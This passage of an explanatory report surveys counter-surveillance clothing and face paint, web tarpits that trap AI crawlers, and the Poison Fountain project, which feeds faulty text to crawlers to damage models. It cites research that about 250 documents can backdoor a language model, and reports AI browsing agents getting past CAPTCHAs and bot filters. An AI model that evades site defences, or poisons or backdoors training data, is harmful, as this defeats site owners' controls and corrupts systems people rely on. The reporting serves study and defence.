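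This was one person in front of one cheap camera, so it shows only that such clothes can sometimes work. The phone result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because phone makers set their devices to reject doubtful matches to keep strangers out. Police looking for a suspect can accept a much weaker match and let an officer decide.

The company Flock has more than 100,000 cameras that read number plates for police across the United States, according to the news site The Blaze. The cameras make many mistakes with ordinary cars. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) cites a Los Angeles police audit in which 32% of the cars that Flock had flagged as stolen were false alarms. Roseville, California, reported that its cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time.

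Police detained the journalist Joel Feder in a borrowed Range Rover after one such error. A police report had recorded a wanted plate without the small number in the middle, and Flock's software had missed the small number on the Range Rover's plate. The software was also tracking four similar cars around Minnesota that week, according to Schneier on Security's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (2026). Hiding the plate might not help a driver much either, because the system can follow cars without plates, as the blog reported in *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* (2026).

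### How a pattern lowers a score

A person detector assigns a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each of many possible boxes in a picture. It reports the boxes that score above a threshold, often 0.5. To hide someone, a pattern has to lower the score of every box around that person below the threshold.

Write x for the picture, p for the pattern and sᵢ for the score of box i. Let t stand for one way the pattern might look to the camera, for example tilted, shaded or blurred. One common approach is to search for the p that makes

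average over t of maxᵢ sᵢ(t(x, p))

as small as possible. The average matters because a pattern that works only when flat and evenly lit is no use on a moving body. Unlike a perturbation on a photograph, the pattern needn't be hard to see. It can use any colours that a printer can reproduce.

A person detector might give a man in a plain shirt a confidence score of 0.85, but only 0.4 if his shirt has a pattern designed to fool it. With a threshold of 0.5, the software does not detect him in the patterned shirt. The camera still records him, and an operator who lowers the threshold to 0.3 will find him again, but the software will also mistake more objects, such as coat stands and posters, for people.

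In 2010 the artist Adam Harvey introduced CV Dazzle, which used asymmetrical make-up and hairstyles to break up the areas of light and dark that face detectors of the time relied on. Newer detectors work differently. In 2019 Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé at KU Leuven in Belgium described a printed patch that could hide a person from a detector, as Biometric Update's *Novel techniques that can trick object detection systems sounds familiar alarm* reported. A T-shirt that followed in 2020 hid moving wearers 52% to 63% of the time in physical tests, according to Biometric Update's *Researchers look for biometric systems' blind spots*. By 2022 researchers were covering whole garments with repeating patterns so that a camera would catch part of the design from any side.

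*Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020) argues that the Leuven team's physical testing didn't support broad claims such as its statement that the patches "work quite well in hiding persons". The paper's main concern is safety, because someone who trusts a pattern that doesn't work may be in danger.

### Folds, distance and unknown models

Fabric bends and stretches as people move, which distorts a pattern calculated to fool a detector. *Physical Adversarial Attacks vs The Sim-to-Real Gap*, by a researcher at the American contractor Two Six Technologies, describes two failed attempts to hide people from a detector with everyday materials, including coloured duct tape. The simulation had left out how the materials would wrap around a body, bend and fall into shadow.

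Distance blurs the pattern until the camera no longer picks up its detail, and changing light alters its colours. A detector the pattern wasn't designed to fool can reduce its effect even more. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) describes clothing designed to fool heat-sensing cameras. In digital tests, a pattern calculated against a single detector succeeded 26% of the time on one unfamiliar detector and 58% on another. When the researchers calculated it against several detectors at once, the figures rose to 70% and 80%. The physical clothing's success rate fell only from 83% to 78% over five hours of wear.

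Researchers are also making progress on viewing angle. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports camouflage clothing that succeeded more than 90% of the time at most angles around the wearer. Ordinary camouflage had almost no effect, which suggests that the clothing works because its pattern was calculated, and that busy fabric alone wouldn't be enough.

Camera makers may not be able to stop patterned clothing from fooling detectors by adding a standard defence. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports that one outfit got past several defences proposed by other researchers. But the physical tests used only two people, both aged between 22 and 28 and at least 178 centimetres tall. Shorter people, older people and people in wheelchairs would give a detector a different outline, with the pattern in a different place.

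### A T-shirt that hides its own pattern

Patterns that fool software tend to attract people's attention. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a T-shirt that looks plain black until its wearer switches on battery-powered heating pads. The black dye turns clear at about 30 °C and reveals a coloured pattern underneath. The warm pads also form shapes that confuse an infrared camera. The change takes 50 seconds.

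The team filmed people in rooms, a lift, a shopping centre and a street, and reported a success rate above 80%, meaning the detector found people in the patterned shirt less than a fifth as often as in plain clothes.

The shirt worked only within a viewing angle of 35° and up to 30 metres away. Beyond 30 metres, the coloured pattern became too small and blurred, although the infrared one still worked. The four detectors in the digital tests were old, and the newest dated from 2020.

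In those digital tests, the pattern succeeded less often with ordinary cameras. On one standard set of pictures, it succeeded 54% of the time against the weakest detector and 38% against the strongest. Patterns usually work less well once printed, but these seem to have worked better. Part of the difference may be that the team printed only its ten best patterns, and the filmed scenes may have been easier than the picture collection. A hot day might reveal the pattern when the wearer doesn't want it to.

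Long and colleagues present the shirt as a privacy tool, but several of them work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, and soldiers could also use clothing that hides them from both kinds of camera. The shirt is still a prototype with wires and a power bank, and it is far from being a product a protester could buy.

### noRecognition

The most widely reported project of 2026 was noRecognition. Bill Swearingen, a Kansas City man who runs the security company SIXCYBER, started it after he considered going to a protest and worried that cameras might record who attended. His software generates a pattern, puts it on a picture of a person and checks whether detection programs still find that person. It then adjusts the pattern and tries again. Wilmore (2026) reported in *No Recognition* that the work would have taken about seven years on Swearingen's home computer, and that a local start-up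 programme provided a machine that could do it in three months.

By August Swearingen had run about 31 million tests. According to TechSpot, he told reporters that his patterns could defeat all 11 open-source detection programs he had tried, including software used in systems associated with Flock, Axon's police body cameras and Clearview AI. On 7 August, at the Def Con security conference, he presented a 2009 Toyota Yaris covered in one of the patterns. He had driven it past a live Flock camera with help from the YouTube channel Donut Media. *An "invisible" car?* (Cluley, 2026) reports that the camera recorded the car but its software logged nothing. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen said, though he added that the wheels had been a challenge.

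Swearingen told Fast Company, in *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), that he could beat any single model he had tested and was now looking for "that one pattern that works across many models at once". His claim about 11 programs therefore doesn't mean that one hoodie defeats all of them. A person walking through a city needs a pattern that works on many models, because she can't change clothes for each make of camera.

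The 31 million tests were also digital. In June, Wilmore reported that much of the work was still simulation and that Swearingen hoped to test the patterns on real cameras soon. *DarkCogswell* (2026), a summary of the project's research page on the hobby blog hamradio.my, lists five person detectors, four face detectors and two face recognition models. One of the person detectors came from the software of a camera already on sale, so Swearingen didn't need a surrogate for that camera. Patterned clothing hid the simulated wearer from this detector in 148 of 240 pictures, or 61.7%. The project also tests a plain black garment of the same size and subtracts its score, a sensible check on whether the effect comes simply from covering the body.

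However, the 61.7% chance of escaping detection applies to a single picture. A camera takes many pictures of anyone who passes, and detecting the wearer in one may be enough. If each picture were an independent trial, the wearer would escape detection in ten in a row less than 1% of the time (0.617¹⁰ ≈ 0.008). Neighbouring frames look much alike, so the real chance would be higher, but it could still be far below 61.7%.

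The car is the best real-world evidence. Its plate was uncovered, so the wrap probably worked by stopping the software from detecting a vehicle, which would leave it with no plate to read. Neither TechSpot nor Cluley reports how many times the car was driven past the camera or the result for the same Yaris without its wrap. That comparison matters especially with a system as unreliable as Roseville's, because a camera that often misreads ordinary plates might also occasionally miss an ordinary car. The wrap may well have worked that day, but a single demonstration by its maker doesn't show how often it would work on another street, in rain or after a software update.

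Swearingen also has a commercial interest in his results. In the same week as Def Con, he launched a Kickstarter campaign for patterned clothes, which raised more than $40,000 against a target of $5,000. He has also talked about licensing patterns to clothing brands. This interest doesn't make his results false, and he told Wilmore that he wanted to prove the research before thinking much about business. But customers are paying for the clothes before anyone independent has published a test of them.

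He keeps his strongest patterns private so that camera companies can't train their software on them. As with Glaze, this secrecy makes the tool harder for outsiders to check. The patterns also become harder to keep secret once people wear them in public, where cameras will record them. According to Fast Company, each garment will carry a pattern made for one person, which should help against software that recognises exact designs. A company could still photograph a few dozen garments and train a detector on what their patterns have in common.

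The security expert Bruce Schneier criticised adversarial clothing in general the day before Swearingen's presentation. In Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), he worried that it was "mostly security theater". He argued that nobody should trust such clothes without serious testing, and that even a tested design could fail against the next version of the software. Swearingen partly answers the first point by testing his patterns, at least on a computer. His answer to the second is weaker. His system produces new patterns every minute, but a customer can't replace her hoodie every time a camera company updates its software, and she probably won't know when it has.

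### Painted faces

Defeating face recognition requires something on or near the face. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) updated the idea behind CV Dazzle by having a program choose the colours, angles and widths of stripes and chevrons to paint on a face. They wanted one pattern that would work on everybody and that an amateur could apply in five to ten minutes.

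Researchers first used an image generator to add face paint to photographs. Their best calculated pattern cut average accuracy across ten face recognition models to 0.26. They then painted 20 people and took 1,120 photographs. Average accuracy was 0.995 for bare faces, 0.95 with a random pattern and 0.80 with the best calculated one. The paint defeated recognition about three times in four in the simulation, but only one time in five on real faces.

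The models' results also varied widely around the average. One older model's accuracy fell to 0.49, while five of the ten stayed above 0.90. The photographs were sharp and evenly lit, which helped the software, so the paint might work better against a badly placed street camera. Several participants couldn't unlock their phones while wearing it. Borsukiewicz and colleagues concede that covering the face would usually be simpler and hide people better. They see the paint as a way to make mass surveillance more expensive. The Luxembourg Army paid for the research and may be interested in other uses.

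### Seven disguises and 39 people

For *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (2026), Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues asked six product designers what they would do if they didn't want a camera to recognise them, without discussing how the software works. The designers came up with 120 ideas in two hours. The team made rough versions of 50 and tried them on themselves during the 2021 lockdown, and 19 worked. Masks that left the eyes and the bridge of the nose visible failed, and so did most make-up.

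The team then built seven disguises. Three were snoods (stretchy tubes pulled up over the face) printed with lines, blobs or crosses. The others were safety goggles, glasses with small lights along the frame, a straw hat with white lights under the brim, and a cap that shone coloured light on the face.

In a first round, 14 people walked through a hall, down a corridor and up to a camera at face height, like one at a passport gate. The software did badly in the hall and corridor, where the cameras pointed down and the corridor lighting was uneven. The team therefore ran the main experiment, with 39 participants, at the face-height camera, where recognition was easiest. The team classed 22 participants as white, 9 as brown and 8 as black. The software had one good photograph of each person on file, and it identified the person in a recording as whoever it matched in the most frames.

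In January 2024 the team ran the same recordings through three newer models. The table shows the share of people the best system identified correctly, first with the models in the 2023 evaluation and then with the newer ones.

| Disguise | White participants | Brown participants | Black participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.89 → 1.00 | 0.88 → 1.00 |
| Snood with lines | 0.18 → 0.76 | 0.33 → 1.00 | 0.25 → 0.62 |
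| Snood with blobs | 0.33 → 0.90 | 0.33 → 0.89 | 0.25 → 0.50 |
| Snood with crosses | 0.48 → 0.95 | 0.56 → 1.00 | 0.50 → 1.00 |
| Goggles | 0.40 → 0.68 | 0.44 → 0.89 | 0.43 → 0.38 |
| Hat with white lights on | 0.55 → 0.45 | 0.78 → 1.00 | 0.75 → 0.88 |

Much of the improvement came from better face detection. When white participants wore the lined snood, the best older system detected their faces 42 times across all their recordings, and the best newer one detected them 361 times. For the snood with blobs, detections rose from 6 to 351. The older system's score of 0.33 for that snood is therefore based on only six detected faces.

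A disguise can stop working simply because face recognition software improves in general. As far as anyone knows, nobody had trained the new models to see through snoods. The most successful, QMagFace, was built to handle poor-quality images of all kinds. It is based on MagFace, which had defeated Fawkes 1.0 without being designed to.

The lit hat was an exception among white participants, becoming slightly more effective, probably because bright light washed out the nose and the outline of the face. In 2023 the best system identified 0.88 of black participants with the hat's lights off and 0.75 with them on, a difference of one person out of eight. These figures don't support the team's conclusion that the light made black participants easier to recognise. Goggles also remained effective among black participants, though the drop from 0.43 to 0.38 is too small to be meaningful in such a small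 group.

The table also favors the software, because it reports the result from whichever system did best against each disguise. An operator has to choose one system in advance. With one fixed version of QMagFace, accuracy on white participants in the lined snood was 0.62 instead of 0.76.

The team then added 3,000 strangers to the 39 people on file, which is closer to a real watch list. Accuracy for undisguised white participants fell only from 1.00 to 0.95. For white participants wearing snoods, it fell from 0.62 to 0.20 with the lined snood, from 0.71 to 0.30 with the blobs and from 0.50 to 0.24 with the goggles. A glimpse of someone's eyes through thin fabric may be enough to pick him out of 39 people but not out of more than 3,000. The snoods now worked again for white participants but did little for brown participants, whom the system still identified 75% of the time whichever of the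 three they wore.

Newer models made the disguises less effective, while a larger database made some of them more effective, and the study doesn't show which effect would be larger on the street. Petrelli and colleagues had promised participants that their videos would stay on the team's computers, so the team used only open-source software. They expected commercial systems to perform better. They had also toned down some disguises for comfort, replacing ultraviolet lights in the glasses with a few ordinary ones, and later called this decision a mistake.

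Disguises can also cause trouble for other people. When the software failed to recognise white participants, it often named somebody else, most frequently one bearded man from India. It named him 55 times when the participants wore no disguise and about 950 times when they did. Each person made ten recordings in disguise, including those with the lights off, and only one without, so the rate per recording rose by about 70%. If a shop's system made the same mistake, a guard might question an innocent customer.

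### What a disguise leaves exposed

People notice disguises. A printed snood over the whole face may confuse a camera, but it will also attract the attention of security guards, who can follow someone without any software. Swearingen told Wilmore that he wanted to make a scarf so ordinary that someone sitting next to the wearer wouldn't suspect anything. One of Petrelli's colleagues had the simpler idea of wearing the goggles and dressing as a maintenance worker.

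A striking pattern can also make a person or car easier to find with software that searches by appearance. In 2019 a start-up called Traces AI was already tracking people by their clothes and hairstyles while blurring their faces, according to Biometric Update's *Technologies offered to defeat facial recognition and provide alternative for tracking*. If a patterned hoodie fails to hide its wearer from one camera, an investigator can search footage from the others for the same hoodie. A wrapped Yaris is also easy to search for, since few cars look like it.

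Some systems don't need the face or clothes. Gait recognition identifies people by how they walk, and Petrelli and colleagues suggest that it might have worked better in their hall and corridor because it can use low-resolution video. Phones regularly connect to nearby masts, so the network's records show roughly where their owners have been. A protester who covers her face but carries her own phone still leaves a record with her phone company. Friends walking beside her with uncovered faces may also give her away.

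Changing a disguise also does nothing about footage an operator has kept. The operator can search it again with a better model, as Petrelli and colleagues did with their own recordings.

Some people wear these clothes to attract attention. The Mozilla Foundation reports that makers and supporters see raising awareness as a large part of the clothes' value, and critics agree that the clothes do more for awareness than for privacy. A Cap_able jumper can start a conversation about cameras even if it doesn't fool one. If the pattern fails, someone who bought the jumper for that reason loses little, but someone hiding from a stalker or a hostile government could lose a great deal.

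### Laws on covered faces and plates

Face coverings are illegal in some places and situations. A 2010 French law forbids people to wear clothing in public that is intended to conceal the face, with exceptions such as for health, work and festivals. A snood pulled up over the face would probably break this law, but a patterned jumper wouldn't. Face paint is harder to classify because it isn't clothing.

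Germany's federal law on assemblies bans demonstrators from wearing anything that is suited to preventing identification and worn for that purpose, which could include paint. Several German states have replaced it with their own versions. In England and Wales, police with the right authorisation can order people in a particular area to remove anything they are wearing wholly or mainly to hide their identity. Some American states still have anti-mask laws that they passed against the Ku Klux Klan.

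Several of these rules depend on the wearer's purpose, which creates a problem for sellers. A scarf has many innocent uses, but if it is advertised as protection from face recognition, the advertising is evidence of why somebody bought it. The usual patterned T-shirt avoids this problem because it leaves the face uncovered, but for the same reason it does little against face recognition.

Covering a number plate is illegal in most places, so the noRecognition wrap leaves the plate uncovered. The Blaze reports that a researcher named Max Harari designed a grey pattern for the frame around a plate, intended to stop software from detecting the plate while people can still read it. The pattern may satisfy a law that only requires a readable plate. It looks much riskier in California, where the Vehicle Code forbids frames and other devices that make it harder for police electronic equipment to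 read a plate. The Californian rule doesn't mention patterns on the rest of the car, and Cluley thinks it's not yet clear whether a wrap designed to fool cameras could itself become an offence.

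## Trapping web crawlers (Nepenthes and Iocaine)

Nepenthes and Iocaine are free tarpits, programs that keep web crawlers busy with endless worthless pages. The term "tarpit" comes from older programs that slowed down spammers and computer worms. Independent developers released both tools in January 2025, when many site owners were complaining that crawlers ignored requests to stay away and overloaded their servers. Site owners can change their tarpits when crawlers adapt.

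### Asking crawlers to stay away

Websites usually use robots.txt, a text file at the site's main address, to ask crawlers to stay off certain pages. The file can set different rules for different crawlers, and many sites also use it to ask crawlers to wait a certain time between pages. The convention dates from 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, made it a formal standard in 2022.

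The file works only if a crawler's operator sets the crawler to fetch and obey it. The operator can also send the crawler out under a false name. Site owners need to know which names to list, and one company may use several. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) lists GPTBot, which collects training material for OpenAI, separately from ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages while somebody is using ChatGPT. Owners have still made heavy use of the file. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that more than 28% of the most actively maintained sources in C4, a large training collection, became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024.

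Some site owners don't mind crawlers copying their content but can't cope with the traffic. The Community Science Institute, a small organisation in Ithaca, New York, publishes water quality data and encourages people to download it. In *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with LOGRIP*, Hoetzlein (2025) counted more than 150,000 page requests to its site in 20 days and estimated that 80% to 95% came from AI crawlers and other bots, which slowed the site for human visitors. The requests came from all over the world and at all hours, which is good evidence that they were automated but doesn't show what the data was for. Most stayed within the usual speed limits for a single visitor, so many crawlers together could overload the site even if each one kept within those limits.

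### Which crawlers comply

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested compliance on a busy website run by their university. They changed its robots.txt every two weeks, first asking crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, then telling most of them to keep to one section of the site, and finally telling most of them to stay away entirely. The university exempted eight crawlers, mostly those of search engines, from the two stricter versions. The table shows how much of each crawler's activity complied.

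| Crawler | Operator promises to obey | Waited 30 seconds | Kept to one section | Stayed away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Yes | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Yes | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Yes | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Applebot | Yes | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot | No | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | No | 40% | 0% | 3% |
| Average for the study | | 62% | 31% | 26% |

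In the last test, a crawler could comply only by requesting nothing except robots.txt, so a score of 100% means that it checked the file and left. The scores for waiting are harder to interpret because many crawlers already waited 30 seconds between pages before they were told to.

Large AI companies' crawlers complied more than their reputation suggests, at least when robots.txt banned them entirely. Headless browsers, which run without a screen and often hide a scraper's identity, did worst, scoring 1% for compliance with the full ban. Some apparent violations may come from impostors using a well-known crawler's name, or from crawlers using an old copy of the file. On other sites in the study, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers rechecked the file within a week. The compliance results come from one site in early 2025, so they are weak evidence of how a particular company's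 crawler behaves now.

An IETF group is working on an update that would let site owners state how AI companies may use their pages. This would help with companies that already obey owners' instructions, but the tarpit builders were worried about companies that ignore them.

### How the maze works

A basic crawler downloads a page, adds its links to a queue and moves on to the next address in the queue. A tarpit fills that queue with links that lead only to more of its own pages. The program generates each page, with a fresh set of links, only when a crawler requests it. If every page has a dozen new links, a crawler that has fetched 100 pages has about 1,100 more waiting. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, a crawl of an ordinary site ran out of pages after 395 requests, while a crawl of Iocaine still had 5,053 addresses waiting when the researchers stopped it at 1,500 requests.

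The text usually comes from a Markov chain, a method that counts which words follow which in a source text. If "harbour" follows "the" three times in the source and "boat" follows it once, the program writes "harbour" after "the" three times out of four. The result resembles language for a few words at a time. One Iocaine page, for example, included the phrase "guard would suddenly appear from round the table". Generating text this way takes far less computing than running a language model, so even a cheap server can produce many pages.

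Some tarpits also reply slowly. If each page takes a minute to arrive, a crawler can fetch at most 1,440 pages a day over one connection, but it can open thousands of connections at once.

### Nepenthes

A programmer who uses the name Aaron B made Nepenthes and told 404 Media that it was partly a work of art and partly an expression of rage at how the internet was developing (*Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*). Website owners can use it defensively, to hide real pages among so many false ones that a crawler is unlikely to find them, or offensively, to waste AI companies' resources. Aaron B's website warned that the code was deliberately malicious and that people should run it only if they were comfortable with that.

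Aaron B said that crawlers had hit the pages millions of times. On the forum Hacker News, somebody claiming to run an AI company replied that a crawler could easily avoid such a trap. In principle it could, by limiting the number of pages it requests per site. Aaron B answered that several million lines of server logs showed even Google's crawler getting caught. Those logs show that crawlers kept requesting pages, but a million requests may matter little to a large company. 404 Media also reported that OpenAI's crawler had once made more than three million requests in a day to another site, which had billions of linked pages.

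### Iocaine

Gergely Nagy, a Hungarian programmer who runs his own servers, named Iocaine after a poison in *The Princess Bride*. He told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that he at first served crawlers the script of *Bee Movie*. That stopped being enough because many crawlers hid their identity.

Nepenthes catches crawlers that follow a link into its maze. Iocaine checks every request to a site and gives suspected bots a maze page whatever address they asked for, while other visitors get the real page. According to its documentation, iocaine 1.0.0 wasn't meant to slow crawlers down. By version 3.5.1, the documentation described it mainly as a way to reduce the load on a site.

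Iocaine can also trap crawlers that run a real browser and look like people. Every link in the maze contains a piece of text that Iocaine uses nowhere else. A visitor that requests an address containing this text must have got it from the maze, directly or through another crawler, so Iocaine can send the visitor back in without having to work out what it is. This works only if the trap has already caught a simpler crawler that passes on the addresses it finds.

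During the interview, Nagy's server was handling about 260 requests a second, and he said 99% came from trapped bots. He said it had at one time sent about 30 million junk pages a day, with a record of 70 million. These are his own figures, and the maze inflates them because each page can lead to a dozen more requests. They don't show how much traffic his real pages would have received without Iocaine.

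Nagy says he sends junk instead of error messages because some crawlers responded to errors by coming back in disguise and in greater numbers, but behaved better when they seemed to be getting data. He also hopes the junk will ruin the models, and the United Nations University suggests that gibberish could degrade training data. Nagy seems to be relying on a finding that about 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a model, but that requires text written for the purpose, not random nonsense. Public training filters also let through only 16.4% of the tarpit text in one of Zhang and colleagues' tests.

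Cloudflare later offered its ordinary customers a similar maze, called AI Labyrinth, so they don't have to run one themselves. It sends visitors that Cloudflare has identified as bots to decoy pages written by AI (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026, *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*).

### What each side pays

As an illustration with invented prices, suppose a crawler downloads a million maze pages of 10 kilobytes each. The site's owner pays 5 cents a gigabyte to send data, the crawler's operator pays 2 cents a gigabyte per month to store it, and each pays 4 cents an hour for computing. The owner's server needs 1 millisecond to make a page. A simple crawler needs 5 milliseconds to process it, and one that opens every page in a full browser needs 1 second.

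| Cost of a million pages | Site owner | Simple crawler | Crawler with a full browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending 10 gigabytes | $0.50 | – | – |
| Computing | $0.01 | $0.06 | $11.11 |
| Storage for one month | – | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Total | $0.51 | $0.26 | $11.31 |

At these prices, the owner pays about twice as much as the operator of a simple crawler. An operator whose crawler runs a full browser would pay more than the owner, but still only about $340 a day at Nagy's 30 million pages a day. If the crawler's capacity is limited, the pages it fails to fetch while stuck may matter more than the money. A page limit per site would cap both losses.

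Many owners pay a flat monthly fee, so crawler traffic slows their site instead of raising their bill. Nagy's server went down for a few hours when bots requested maze addresses about 4,000 times a second and it could serve only a fraction of them. He solved the problem by having the server cut the connection as soon as it recognised a maze address. He was then using the maze to identify crawlers and ordinary blocking to get rid of them. Blocking can also work without a maze. Hoetzlein calculated that a list of blocked network addresses, built from patterns in the server's logs, would have cut traffic to the water quality site by 94%.

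### A billion requests

Dan Silvers (2026) reports much larger numbers in *Feeding the Crawlers*, a talk at the IETF's July meeting in Vienna. He built a website for a fictional company, with tens of billions of possible addresses. He published a robots.txt file and neither blocked nor slowed any crawler. The server answered in about a hundredth of a second, so this was a maze without the slow replies.

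It served a billion requests in five months, for 969 million different addresses. The table shows some of the biggest visitors.

| Crawler | Requests | Of these, for robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Qwen | 247.6 million | 91 |
| OpenAI GPTBot | 150.7 million | 5 |
| Tencent | 97.1 million | 836 |
| Anthropic ClaudeBot | 63.1 million | 244,916 |
| SemrushBot (search marketing) | 45.7 million | 1,043,673 |
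| Meta ExternalAgent | 32.6 million | 1 |

Silvers's slides don't show which pages the file put off limits, if any, so these figures measure how much the crawlers requested, not whether they ignored the file. A company may also fetch the file once and share it among many machines. Alibaba's crawler identified itself as an ordinary Chrome browser arriving from Google, which would have made it hard for a site owner to block it by name. At one point it overwhelmed the server.

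The experiment weakens the Hacker News objection, since the crawlers of several rich companies were still collecting hundreds of millions of worthless pages 18 months after Nepenthes came out. The results also hint that crawlers may limit how many pages they take from each site. Silvers spread the site over many subdomains, and 16 of those he listed each drew between 9.3 and 10.5 million requests. He suspects that many crawlers treat each subdomain as a separate site when managing traffic. The similar totals would fit a limit per site, but they might only mean that the subdomains were much alike. Ten million pages would be a generous limit, and the figures are not evidence that the visits hurt the companies.

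### Chatbots that don't need to visit

A maze for AI crawlers can't keep a page out of a chatbot's answers if the chatbot gets the page from another source. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to trace those sources with canary tokens, which are harmless details that reveal where information came from. The researchers set up 20 websites about invented people and companies, and gave each visitor a different version. Google's crawler might be shown that Alice comes from New York, while a visitor using Chrome is shown that she comes from Los Angeles. Two months later, the researchers asked chatbots about Alice. If a chatbot answered "New York", that suggested it had got the information through Google, though the researchers counted a link only when at least two details matched.

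The researchers obtained results for 18 of 22 chatbots. Ten of the 18 returned details that the sites had shown only to the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave. Some of these links are expected, such as Gemini's use of Google, but Grok, Qwen and Perplexity also returned Google's versions, and no public documentation describes their connection to Google. Six chatbots returned details that the sites had shown to visitors identifying themselves as ordinary browsers.

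The researchers then took ten of the sites offline and used robots.txt to ban all crawlers from the other ten. Over the next two weeks, 12 of the 18 chatbots still returned content from both groups. Only Duck.ai stopped in both cases. The bans came after the crawlers had visited, so this test shows how long old copies last, not whether a ban from the first day would have worked. But an owner who wants to stay out of these chatbots may have to leave the search engines as well, which is impractical for most businesses.

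### AI agents and the checks at the door

An AI agent that browses for a user is harder to trap than a bulk crawler because it usually visits one page or form rather than following every link. A tarpit like Iocaine also has to recognise a visitor as a bot before diverting it. Fayolle and colleagues tested seven common defences, separately and in two combinations, against six AI agents in early 2026. An agent succeeded if it reached the protected page and submitted a form there.

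All six agents got past robots.txt, a filter that refuses known bot names, and Anubis, which makes a visitor's computer solve a small calculation before it shows the page. Anubis stopped the study's three simple scrapers, which can't run the necessary code. A CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to tell people from machines) from the company Prosopo stopped most agents, but OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome passed every defence when they used Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model is now more than a year old, so current agents may well do better. In a second test, *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial solving services beat puzzle-based defences every time but succeeded only 23% of the time on average against a Google system that scores visitors without showing them a puzzle.

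Site owners still have some hope of detecting these agents, because Fayolle and colleagues could tell all six from people, and from each other, by combining technical details of their connections and browsers. Settings meant to make an agent stealthier often made it easier to spot. The researchers didn't test AI Labyrinth, because it diverts bots instead of blocking them, so their study doesn't show how an agent would behave inside a maze.

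### Who else gets caught

Search engines use crawlers too. If Google's crawler got stuck in Nepenthes, as Aaron B said, a shop that installed it could find nonsense pages from its site in search results and lose customers. Google's rules also forbid hidden or misleading links, and Google may rank a site lower or remove it for using them. Exempting Google's crawler avoids most of this risk but leaves open the route by which several chatbots got their information in the canary-token study.

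Hosting a tarpit is hardest for the owners of small sites, the people tarpits are supposed to help. Silvers relied on donated computing and network capacity, which these owners are unlikely to have. A limited set of decoys is easier to manage but can still be large. *WebMaze* (2026), a defence against AI programs that scan websites for weaknesses, added 8 to 405 decoy pages to each of 12 web applications and made their content 6 to 61 times bigger in bytes.

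People can also end up in the maze if their browser or privacy software makes them look like a bot. Nagy told Open Source Security that he considers it a bug whenever a human sees the junk, but he didn't say how often that happens.

Web archives have no easy way to keep out pages from these mazes. Common Crawl stored 511 captures from a single Nepenthes maze in the first half of 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues. Academics use the same archive to study the web, and a student with a copy has far fewer resources for removing nonsense than an AI company does. A site owner can exempt an archive's crawler by name, but a scraper can then use that name to get the same exemption.

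## Feeding false text to language models (Poison Fountain)

Poison Fountain, an anonymous project that became public in January 2026, gives website owners faulty text and code to pass on to AI companies' crawlers. Its pages look like ordinary documentation, news or source code but contain mistakes, unlike tarpit pages, which are mostly gibberish. The project's aim goes further than that of Nightshade, whose developers wanted to make unlicensed pictures expensive to use. Poison Fountain's members "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", according to a statement on the project's website quoted by Futurism, a technology news site. They say they agree with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that machine intelligence threatens the human species.

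### An anonymous project

An unnamed person involved told The Register, another news site, that the members work for major US AI companies, but nobody has confirmed this. The same person said that AI had spread too far for anyone to stop it, and that "What's left is weapons." The project's public activity looks more like the work of one person, because a single developer wrote over half of the posts on its Reddit forum and, according to Zhang and colleagues' *Anti-AI in the Wild*, 22.9% of the 3,182 comments. Other members may simply keep quiet. The starting date is also uncertain, since that paper puts the release in December 2025.

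To take part, a site owner sets the web server to recognise crawlers and forward their requests to the project's service, which produces a new page each time. The developer can therefore change the false text on every participating site at once. The developer announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026. Nobody outside the project seems to know how many sites take part. About a quarter of 45 Reddit threads about the tool included a claim that somebody had deployed it.

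Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026, roughly half text and half code, and three of them checked a sample of 322 by hand. They looked for false facts, broken logic, software functions that don't exist and real functions used wrongly. They found at least one such defect in 68% of the sample, at nearly the same rate for text and code. One baseball report named the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that doesn't exist. One program had two branches swapped, so it recorded an empty value whenever there was something to record. They found nothing wrong in the other 32%, so a crawler that collects one of those pages may get usable training text.

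### 250 documents and a trigger

According to SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, the project drew on research into how little malicious data an attacker needs to poison a model. The main study of this kind, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. It reported that about 250 documents could plant a backdoor in a language model, regardless of the model's size within the range tested.

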